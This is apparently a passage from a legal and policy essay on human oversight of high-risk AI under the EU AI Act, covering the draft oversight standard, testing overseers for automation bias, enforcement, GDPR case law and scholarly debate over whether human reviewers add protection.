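None of these tests of scrutiny is compulsory yet. A draft European standard on human oversight has a clause on testing for automation bias, and what providers do in practice will depend largely on its final wording. Two official guides recommend planting errors, but neither is binding. Authorities will be able to fine companies for breaching Article 14, but they will find it much easier to prove that a manual lacks a page on automation bias than that an overseer was unaware of it. Under data protection law, courts look at how a particular decision was made, and Uber has lost a case because its human review was little more than symbolic.

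### The draft standard on human oversight

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing the standard, prEN 18229-3, at the Commission's request. In December 2025, AESIA still listed a single draft covering logging, transparency and human oversight. The committee has since split that draft. Part 1 now covers only logging, as the title of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows, and Part 3 covers human oversight. Germany's standards institute, DIN, published Part 3 on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

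Part 3 contains terms, requirements and guidance for every sector, and DIN describes it as primarily intended for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It is therefore written more for the firm that sells the CV-ranking tool than for the hospital that uses it. The draft costs at least €105.20, but DIN publishes the table of contents free of charge. The main topics are:

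- risk scenarios, the time available to react, and the overseer's "overload and conflict";
- three kinds of oversight measure, namely retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring;
- conditions for leaving measures to the deployer, with limits on the risk that may remain;
- awareness of automation bias and testing for it;
- functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing outputs and for reaching a safe state;
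- remote biometric identification, including the reviewers' independence and competence.

Several of these headings address gaps in the Act. Article 14(5) does not define "separately", but the draft has a clause on "independence mechanisms" for reviewers. Article 14 does not mention workload, so the draft's clause on overload could give providers a reason to set a limit in their instructions.

The clause on testing for automation bias goes further than Article 14(4)(b), which requires only that overseers be enabled to remain aware of it. But awareness and testing together take up less than a page, compared with about two pages for biometric identification, which leaves little room for a test method, a sample size and a pass mark. If the clause requires only "testing", a firm might argue that a quiz on the definition of automation bias is enough.

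### From draft to presumption of conformity

During a public enquiry, anyone in a participating country can comment through the national standards body, even without being a member. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes the next steps as meetings to resolve the comments, within strict time limits, and a final validation. The Commission also has to assess the text. According to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*, publication of the remaining standards depends on a positive assessment. A standard becomes a harmonised standard under the Act only when the Commission cites it in the Official Journal.

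The standard on quality management took about a year to go from enquiry draft to citation. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) dates the enquiry draft to October 2025 and the end of the formal vote to 11 June 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October 2026. At the same pace, the oversight standard would be cited around August 2027, about four months before the duties begin for Annex III systems. A firm that waited for the final text would have only that long to redesign its ranking screen and test it on recruiters.

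Following the standard will be voluntary, but a firm that follows it will get the presumption of conformity. An annex to the draft lists which clauses correspond to which parts of the Act. If it links the clause on awareness to Article 14(4)(b), an authority that objects to the firm's awareness measures will have to overcome the presumption. The hospital gets no such protection for its own duties under Article 26, because the presumption covers only the requirements for the system.

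The standard could therefore settle much of the dispute about the awareness duty before any court hears a case, though courts would still have final authority over what Article 14 means. If the final text requires only a paragraph in the manual and a reminder on the screen, most firms will do no more than that. If it requires testing overseers with wrong outputs, firms that want the presumption will have to measure how many of those errors overseers catch.

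Outsiders can see little of how the committee makes these choices. The Commission told a complainant that it could not share the minutes of the committee's meetings with the public, citing personal data protection and copyright. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman has also asked whether the Commission would replace deficient standards with "common specifications". The Commission writes these rules itself, and following them gives the same presumption.

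### A reference to the state of research

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the standards refer to the "state of research" on automation bias, and ideally on all biases that affect how people work with AI. Providers would then have to keep up with new findings, as companies in other regulated fields must keep up with the state of technology. They would have accepted such a clause in Article 14 itself, but in 2025 they thought the Act was unlikely to be amended soon. The legislature amended it a year later but left Article 14 unchanged.

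Under this clause, the software firm could hardly rely on a permanent line of text telling recruiters to check the ranking. Skitka and colleagues found no measurable benefit from a constant "Verify" prompt, while trainees who had experienced an aid failing to raise alarms later caught far more of these failures. A firm that knew this research would have to explain why it chose the reminder over practice on realistic errors.

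The main objection to testing for automation bias is cost. Laux and Ruschemeier say that testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but they expect lawmakers and standards bodies to be reluctant to require this of every high-risk system. They suggest a cheaper alternative, a checklist of causes and remedies verified by psychologists. The draft's clause on testing suggests that the committee is less reluctant than they expected, at least about some form of testing.

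Companies also use standards to find out what is enough, but the research on automation bias often leaves this unclear. A provider could cite Buçinca and colleagues in favour of making people answer before seeing the system's answer, and a competitor could cite Everett and colleagues to show that the order made no significant difference. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to respond to such uncertainty by scrutinising who did the research and giving more weight to public or independent institutions. That might discourage firms from commissioning convenient studies, but a small firm still wouldn't know in advance which design to choose.

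### What official guidance asks for

The Commission had apparently issued no guidelines on the high-risk requirements by late November 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary from that summer, lists guidelines on classification, general-purpose AI and transparency, but none on those requirements. Even non-binding guidelines would matter. Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) expects authorities to use the classification guidelines as a benchmark, and they would probably treat guidelines on Article 14 the same way.

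AESIA's guide recommends countering automation bias with training and an assessment of what people have learned. It also recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs. For example, a system that helps officials grant aid might propose an amount that doesn't fit a family's income. The official should notice this, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the right amount. The provider would build the mode. The deployer would use it before launch and in training, and analyse how people respond.

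AESIA would allow this mode only in test environments, because a planted error in live operation could lead to a real one. An official who knows she is being tested may check more carefully than usual, so the results would probably overstate how many errors she would normally catch. The guide's list of documents includes manuals that describe the forced error function, but no record of how many errors people caught.

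According to AESIA, the awareness duty partly means making people aware that they bear final responsibility. The experiment with professional pilots gives little reason to expect such reminders to help much. AESIA also usually recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system, and it is wary of correcting actions afterwards, whereas the draft standard lists retrospective review as one of its three kinds of oversight measure.

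The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, puts more emphasis on results. It is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions. Besides training on automation bias, the checklist includes:

- targets for oversight, such as an error detection rate and an override frequency, with regular reports to management;
- planted anomalies at regular intervals, with a record of how accurately and quickly people respond;
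- periodic tests of how well people decide without the system;
- a maximum workload for each shift;
- audits of a fixed sample of decisions, for example 10%.

An institution that did all this would know far more about its overseers than one that followed only AESIA's list of documents. But the EDPS sets no pass mark, so an institution whose staff caught 20% of planted errors could tick the same box as one whose staff caught 90%. The EDPS also says the checklist is not designed as a formal compliance tool. It may still influence EU institutions, because the EDPS will also supervise them under the AI Act.

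### Who checks compliance

The provider of a CV-ranking tool assesses its own tool, as with most systems in Annex III. It must also register the tool in an EU database, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). Some Annex I products, such as many medical devices, need an outside assessment by a notified body, which covers human oversight.

Under Article 43 as adopted in 2024, the provider of a biometric system may assess its own compliance only if it applies harmonised standards or common specifications in full. Otherwise it needs a notified body. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. Citing the oversight standard would therefore help remove an outside check from some of the systems whose errors do the most harm. The clause on reviewers' independence would have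 to be demanding to make up for that.

After the sale, national market surveillance authorities take over enforcement. They can demand a provider's technical documentation, require the provider to show that its system meets the requirements, and order it to correct the system or take it off the market. Under Article 77, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can ask the authority to organise a test of the system if the documents don't show whether a breach has occurred. The test could in principle include giving recruiters wrong rankings, but the Act doesn't describe a test of this kind.

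Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a provider's breach of Article 14(4)(b) falls under Article 99(4)(a). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. If the software firm is a small company with a turnover of €20 million, it risks at most €600,000. The same limits apply to a deployer that breaches Article 26. Each member state decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined, so a benefits agency might face no fine for failing to train its overseers.

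### Why a breach is hard to prove

Suppose the recruiter rejects a qualified nurse because the tool misread her diploma, and the nurse complains to the authority. To fine the firm under the awareness duty, the authority would have to show that the firm did not enable the recruiter to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is an inner state, but the law can deal with inner states. Laux and Ruschemeier note that criminal courts regularly have to establish intent. However, a burglar's tools and messages may reveal his plans, while a recruiter who approves a ranking leaves the same record whether or not she thought about her own bias.

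Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that automation bias could serve as evidence that the awareness measures failed. It is weak evidence of what the recruiter knew, because wrong recommendations lowered the scores of physicians in the 2025 trial despite their AI training. Over-reliance is better evidence of a breach of the general duty in Article 14(1).

The authority would also have to establish that automation bias occurred, which it can't do from one wrong approval. Repeating the recruiter's work as an experiment would require many decisions and probably cost too much. A standardised test of susceptibility might be cheaper, but none exists for this purpose. Laux and Ruschemeier point to the Implicit Association Test, which is supposed to reveal unconscious prejudice. Psychologists still dispute whether its results predict behaviour.

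For some systems, nobody can say which decisions were wrong. If software helps a judge apply the law, the only way to assess the judgment is through another legal procedure. An authority could compare the judge's decisions with the software's suggestions, but it would have no independent list of correct answers.

That leaves expert witnesses, who would look at the manual, training records, workload and time stamps and infer whether people in those conditions were likely to rely too much on the tool. Laux and Ruschemeier consider this the only viable method for now. They add that the Court of Justice rarely investigates facts itself and relies heavily on what the parties submit, so the outcome could depend on which party's expert is more convincing.

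Much of this evidence would also concern the hospital. If the recruiter had 72 seconds per application, the firm could blame her workload, while the hospital could blame the screen and point out that Article 26 does not mention automation bias. An authority might find strong evidence of over-reliance and still be unable to tell whether the firm or the hospital broke the law. The authority may also arrive too late, because the hospital may have kept its logs for only six months.

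A precise standard would make the authority's task easier. If the standard required firms to test their screens with wrong outputs and keep a report of the results, the authority could ask for that report. It would no longer have to prove what a recruiter was thinking, only that the firm had no report or had ignored a bad result. A firm that chose not to follow the standard would have to show in another way that its awareness measures worked.

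### When a human decision counts as automated

Data protection authorities and courts have dealt with formal sign-offs for longer. Article 22 of the GDPR limits solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company could easily avoid the rule if any human approval were enough. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) explains that the EU data protection authorities' guidelines address this by counting human involvement only if it is meaningful. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider more than one source of information. If the reviewer applies an automated profile without any real influence on the result, the decision is still automated.

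The Court of Justice widened the rule in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in the woman's legal protection, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have to.

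In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already examined the role of human reviewers in a case against Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said that specialists had investigated and that two of them had to agree before it deactivated an account. The court concluded that their involvement was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not made clear how qualified they were. In a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court also found automated decisions, including scores for the likelihood of fraud.

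The drivers did not have to prove that anyone had automation bias. Under the GDPR, the company that controls the data must be able to show that it complies, so gaps in Uber's account of the review counted against Uber. The case also shows that a two-person procedure does not persuade a court if the company can't establish what the two people examined.

### Why meeting Article 14 need not satisfy Article 22

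| | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | GDPR, Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Central question | Are people able to oversee the system effectively? | Did a person have a real influence on this decision? |
| Who must comply | The provider for the design, the deployer for the overseer | Whoever controls the personal data, usually the deployer |
| Typical evidence | Documentation, the screen, training | What the reviewer examined, and her power to change the result |
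| Maximum fine for larger companies | €15 million or 3% of turnover | €20 million or 4% of turnover |

The hospital could buy a well-designed tool, train its recruiter and give her full authority to overrule it. If she then approved 400 rejections a day without opening the files, the firm that supplied the tool might have met Article 14 while the hospital breached Article 22 of the GDPR. Conversely, a recruiter who read every CV before looking at a confusing, badly documented ranking would be making her own decisions, even though the tool did not comply with the AI Act.

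The override rate may also matter more under Article 22 of the GDPR than as a measure of scrutiny. The SCHUFA judgment depended on how strongly the bank relied on the score, and the evidence was that the bank almost always refused applicants with poor scores. A hospital whose recruiter accepted 99% of the rankings would be safer if it could show that she had examined the applications and agreed for her own reasons.

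Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the provider and the deployer might be joint controllers under the GDPR, because Article 14(4)(b) gives the provider a role in how people use the system. The software firm would then share responsibility for unlawful decisions. The firm would probably reply that designing a screen does not amount to deciding why and how the hospital processes applicants' data.

Applicants also need to know that a breach may have occurred. Levitina warns that a company can point to a nominal human reviewer, treat Article 22 of the GDPR as irrelevant and not tell people about the automated part of the decision. The AI Act helps by requiring deployers of Annex III systems to tell applicants that they use one. In February 2025, the Court of Justice also ruled, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that a person subject to an automated decision can demand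 an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data.

The legislature may loosen Article 22. In November 2025, the Commission proposed letting companies rely on the exception for decisions that are necessary for a contract even where a human could have made the same decision. If this became law, the hospital might be able to comply with the GDPR without having a recruiter approve each rejection. A rejected nurse could still ask for a person to review the decision afterwards, and under the authorities' guidelines that review has to be meaningful too.

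## Should the law rely on human overseers at all?

Standards, fines and court rulings are all based on the assumption that people can review automated decisions properly if the law sets the right conditions. Ben Green, an American researcher who studies government algorithms, considers that assumption unproven and thinks public agencies should have to show that human oversight works before relying on it. Experiments partly support him, because people who make decisions with an AI system perform worse on average than the person or the system alone, whichever is better. Defenders of oversight answer that accuracy is not the only reason to keep a person involved.

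### Forty-one oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policy documents: 23 pieces of legislation, eight guidance documents and ten documents on risk assessment tools in the United States. All of them prescribe human oversight, and he argues that they rest on the assumption that people can provide it.

Green objects that people can't do what these policies require. He cites research in which people deferred to wrong outputs, rejected good ones and judged an algorithm's accuracy poorly. Like Bainbridge, he considers the task nearly contradictory, because agencies usually adopt algorithms that perform better than the staff who must check them. Green doubts that training can close this gap.

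Green also argues that oversight rules do harm, because a person who can't catch errors can still make a system look safe. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm, tell critics that a human has the final say, and avoid the question of whether it should use the algorithm at all. One of his examples is an Austrian algorithm that rated job seekers. Officials defending such a system can point to the caseworkers, even if the caseworkers rarely change a rating.

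Evidence supports part of this claim. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* reports that research has so far provided only limited evidence that oversight reduces risks, but strong evidence that adding a human makes people more willing to adopt AI. A caseworker who changes nothing could therefore still win acceptance for the system she oversees. We don't know how many agencies would have given up a flawed system without an overseer to point to, so it is hard to say how much harm the rules do in this way.

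### Who takes the blame

Green also cites the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who described the "moral crumple zone" in 2019. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to a failure takes the blame for a system they barely control, which protects the organisation behind it. After the Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company.

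The AI Act imposes no duties on the overseer, but her employer can still blame her. Article 26 may even make this easier, because it requires the deployer to give her the training and authority to overrule the system. If she confirms a false accusation of fraud, her manager can say that she had everything she needed to prevent it.

Liability law can also reward an organisation for having a nominal overseer. In 2022, the Commission proposed an AI liability directive, which it later withdrew. Laux notes that the draft apparently would not have applied if a human overseer intervened between the AI's output and the damage. Wilson and colleagues argue that this exclusion gave companies an incentive to say there was a "human in the loop" without explaining what the human did.

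### Do people and AI decide better together?

Green's first objection concerns performance. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported how well people performed alone, how well the AI performed alone and how well the two performed together. The paper expresses differences in performance as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores.

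People with AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but slightly worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The second result varied with the task and with whether people or AI were better at it.

| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between given options | −0.27 |
| Creating content | +0.19 (not statistically significant) |
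| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |

The overseer of a high-risk system will often be in the least favourable position. She usually chooses between given options, such as upholding or rejecting a fraud flag, and her employer probably bought the system because it performs better than its staff.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the last two rows with a study that used the same design for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. When classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when to trust the AI.

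The legal implications of this evidence depend on the alternative to oversight. If a benefits agency would otherwise let the system decide alone, adding a caseworker will probably reduce accuracy somewhat. If caseworkers would otherwise decide without the system, giving them access to it will probably improve their decisions. The experiments therefore support Green's doubts about overseers, but not keeping algorithms out of government.

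They are also a limited guide to Article 14. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average result was positive, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The results also varied widely. For example, the knee-scan clinicians and the AI did better together than either did alone.

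*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the same researchers' earlier analysis for generative AI, combining 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, and its margin of error overlaps with the earlier estimate's, so it doesn't show that newer AI has widened this shortfall.

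In the new data, people and AI did better when they divided the work. Gains over people alone were also larger with explanations, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect. Neither finding establishes a cause. AI agents searched for and read the papers and extracted the data for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The researchers excluded simple predictive models and classifiers, so the results are weak evidence about a conventional fraud score.

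### What defenders expect from a person

*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) gives three reasons for human oversight. It can correct errors and bias, it keeps somebody answerable, and it brings empathy into decisions. Experiments on accuracy are mostly relevant to the first reason.

Corrêa and colleagues explain empathy with the example of a student who keeps failing exams. A teacher who talks to the student may discover an undiagnosed learning disability, which a system that applies a fixed standard to the marks alone wouldn't detect. A caseworker who talks to a claimant might likewise learn that she missed a reporting deadline because she was in hospital. The designers of the fraud system can't foresee every such circumstance, and an experiment with a standard set of files would probably leave most of them out.

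Empathy takes time, however, and Corrêa and colleagues criticise the Act for not guaranteeing overseers enough of it. Overseers may also show more empathy to some claimants than to others, for example by excusing a missed deadline more readily. In one of the Dutch experiments, citizens were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype.

Corrêa and colleagues also argue that human oversight helps with accountability. An AI system can't be liable, since it can't compensate anyone or be deterred by the threat of a penalty. An overseer gives victims somebody to hold responsible. Elish warns about this same arrangement, though the argument here considers it from the victim's side. It is fair only if the overseer's responsibility matches their control, and Corrêa and colleagues find, like Laux and Ruschemeier, that the Act divides tasks badly between provider and deployer. The person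 whom the deployer appoints may carry too much of the burden as the "last and weakest link".

Other defenders appeal to dignity. A woman accused of fraud deserves to have somebody consider her case, even if that person makes more mistakes than the software. This argument doesn't depend on error rates, so no meta-analysis can refute it. But it doesn't justify a purely formal sign-off. If the caseworker clicks "confirm" without reading the file, nobody has considered the woman's case, and the agency has misled her by suggesting that somebody did.

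Defenders can also point out that the Act doesn't rely on overseers alone. An overseer who catches a third of the errors that the other safeguards miss is still useful. Corrêa and colleagues accept that oversight can't fix AI's flaws, but regard it as a crucial part of the law. But safeguards work best together when they fail for different reasons, and a caseworker who trusts the system because it has passed a conformity assessment adds less protection than the agency thinks.

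### Judges as overseers

Judges may be unable to oversee a high-risk system alone, even though they should be close to ideal overseers. They have years of legal training, don't answer to a manager with a quota, and have to give reasons that a higher court can examine. In *Judges-in-the-loop?*, Banks (2026) examines what happens if courts make the judges who use such a system responsible for reviewing each output and deciding whether to follow it. After considering the skills, motives and biases that judges bring to this role, Banks concludes that it is too big for them alone and proposes another way of involving them.

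*From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight* (2026) similarly proposes dedicated oversight bodies, because judges may lack full control over the systems they use. These bodies would combine work on a system's design with human review of its use.

A judge who sees one case at a time can't easily notice that the software cites outdated precedents in one case out of twenty, or treats one group of defendants more harshly. She also doesn't choose the software. Neither paper proposes removing judges from the decision, and the Act's recitals say that the final decision in court must remain a human one. For courts, at least, the realistic choice is whether the judge oversees the system alone or with institutional support.

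### Overseeing the overseers

Laux's "institutionalised distrust" applies that idea more generally. He borrows the concept from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. Voters can rely on a government partly because courts, elections and limited terms of office protect them if it governs badly. Laux wants to design human oversight in the same way, because he expects some overseers to lack the competence or motivation to do it well.

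He calls the caseworker who reviews a fraud flag a first-degree overseer, because she can influence the decision before the agency makes it. An auditor who later samples her decisions is a second-degree overseer. At Meta, the Oversight Board oversees content moderators, and in 2022 it had Meta restore a cartoon about the Colombian police that Meta had removed from Facebook.

Laux proposes six principles, which a benefits agency could apply like this:

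- justification: the agency explains why it uses the system and tests how well its caseworkers oversee it;
- periodical mandates: it rotates its outside auditors, so that none of them depends on pleasing it to get the next contract;
- collective decisions: several people decide where one might be biased or have a bad motive;
- limited competence of institutions: no single auditor or authority has unchecked power over oversight;
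- justiciability and accountability: claimants can appeal or go to court;
- transparency: the agency publishes how its oversight works and what the tests found.

These principles can conflict. An auditor who must leave after three years takes her knowledge of the system with her. Laux expects all six to help against bad incentives, but is less sure that they make overseers more competent. Group decisions, for example, can amplify individual errors. He thinks the two-person rule for biometric identification makes more sense as protection against bad incentives. To improve judgement, he would add a third person, because two are almost always too few to benefit from pooling their views.

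Several layers of reviewers could also encourage social loafing, so the second layer should do something different from the first, such as blind re-review of a random sample.

### One fraud model, three answers

Green calls his alternative institutional oversight, and it has two stages, both before an agency adopts an algorithm. First, the agency has to justify using an algorithm for this kind of decision at all, and provide empirical evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. Green presumes that the oversight doesn't work until the agency proves otherwise. The public then reviews the agency's justification, and the agency can go ahead only with democratic approval.

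Suppose the agency wants to introduce the fraud model and tests it on 1,000 flags from closed cases, of which 50 are known to be wrong. Its caseworkers reject 20 of the 50 wrong flags and 10 of the 950 correct ones. Their review reduces errors from 50 to 40, but 30 innocent people would still face an accusation.

Under Green's proposal, the agency could tell the public that its caseworkers catch two in five false accusations, but not that they protect innocent people in general. The public would then decide whether that is good enough. Corrêa and colleagues would probably want to keep the caseworkers because they clear 20 innocent people, and to give the caseworkers more time and better screens because they miss the other 30. Laux would want the agency to publish the result, have second-degree overseers sample the decisions after launch, and give those 30 people an effective appeal.

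| | Green | Corrêa and colleagues | Laux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agency show in advance that oversight works? | It has to, with evidence | It should test the overseers' tasks, but accuracy is only one aim | Yes, if people agree on what counts as a good result |
| Who bears the burden? | The agency, before adoption | Provider and deployer, who should cooperate from before first use | The agency, with auditors, courts and the public checking it |
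| What if oversight fails the test? | The agency can't rely on it to justify the system | Improve the conditions and keep the person | Redesign the roles, add checks and keep human control |

All three would have the agency test its caseworkers. Corrêa and colleagues also argue that the Act already requires this, because the deployer's freedom under Article 26(3) to organise oversight comes with an obligation to identify and test the overseer's tasks. The wording offers little support for that reading, since the paragraph protects the deployer's freedom and doesn't mention testing. Deployers who carry out an impact assessment under Article 27 must describe their oversight, but they don't have to prove that it works.

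Laux disagrees with Green mainly about what a test can establish. He sees good reason to demand evidence when there is a workable benchmark, such as avoiding deaths and injuries. He is more doubtful about fundamental rights, because people would first have to agree on what a fair outcome is, and a precise figure could create an illusion of certainty. The fraud model raises both kinds of question. The agency can check whether a claimant had undeclared income in March, but no set of closed cases will settle whether it is fair for the model to flag single parents twice as often as couples.

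Green has a good answer for the second kind of question. If the agency can't say what its caseworkers should achieve on fairness, it shouldn't present them as a safeguard against unfair treatment. His burden of proof seems reasonable for the first kind, because the agency has data from closed cases and chooses whether to use the model, while a claimant has no such data or choice. But a test before launch doesn't stay valid for long if the agency doubles the caseload or the provider updates the model, so Green's proof would need something like Laux's later checks.

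They differ most on what should happen if the caseworkers turn out to catch almost nothing. Removing them could leave the agency with an automated decision that the GDPR restricts, and keeping them would falsely reassure claimants. Green's approach suggests not using the model for this decision. But caseworkers without a model also miss fraud and accuse innocent people, and few agencies have measured how often, so a fair test would include their unaided decisions. However, a model can repeat the same mistake in thousands of files, as Robodebt did, while a caseworker's mistake affects one claimant at a time.

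Green's proposal is harder to apply to a private employer. A hospital that buys a CV-ranking tool has no electorate to approve the purchase, and Laux also wrote his principles mainly for public institutions. A legislature could still require the hospital to test its recruiters before using the tool and to report the results to the supervisory authority. The authority would then have to decide how many mistakes to accept.
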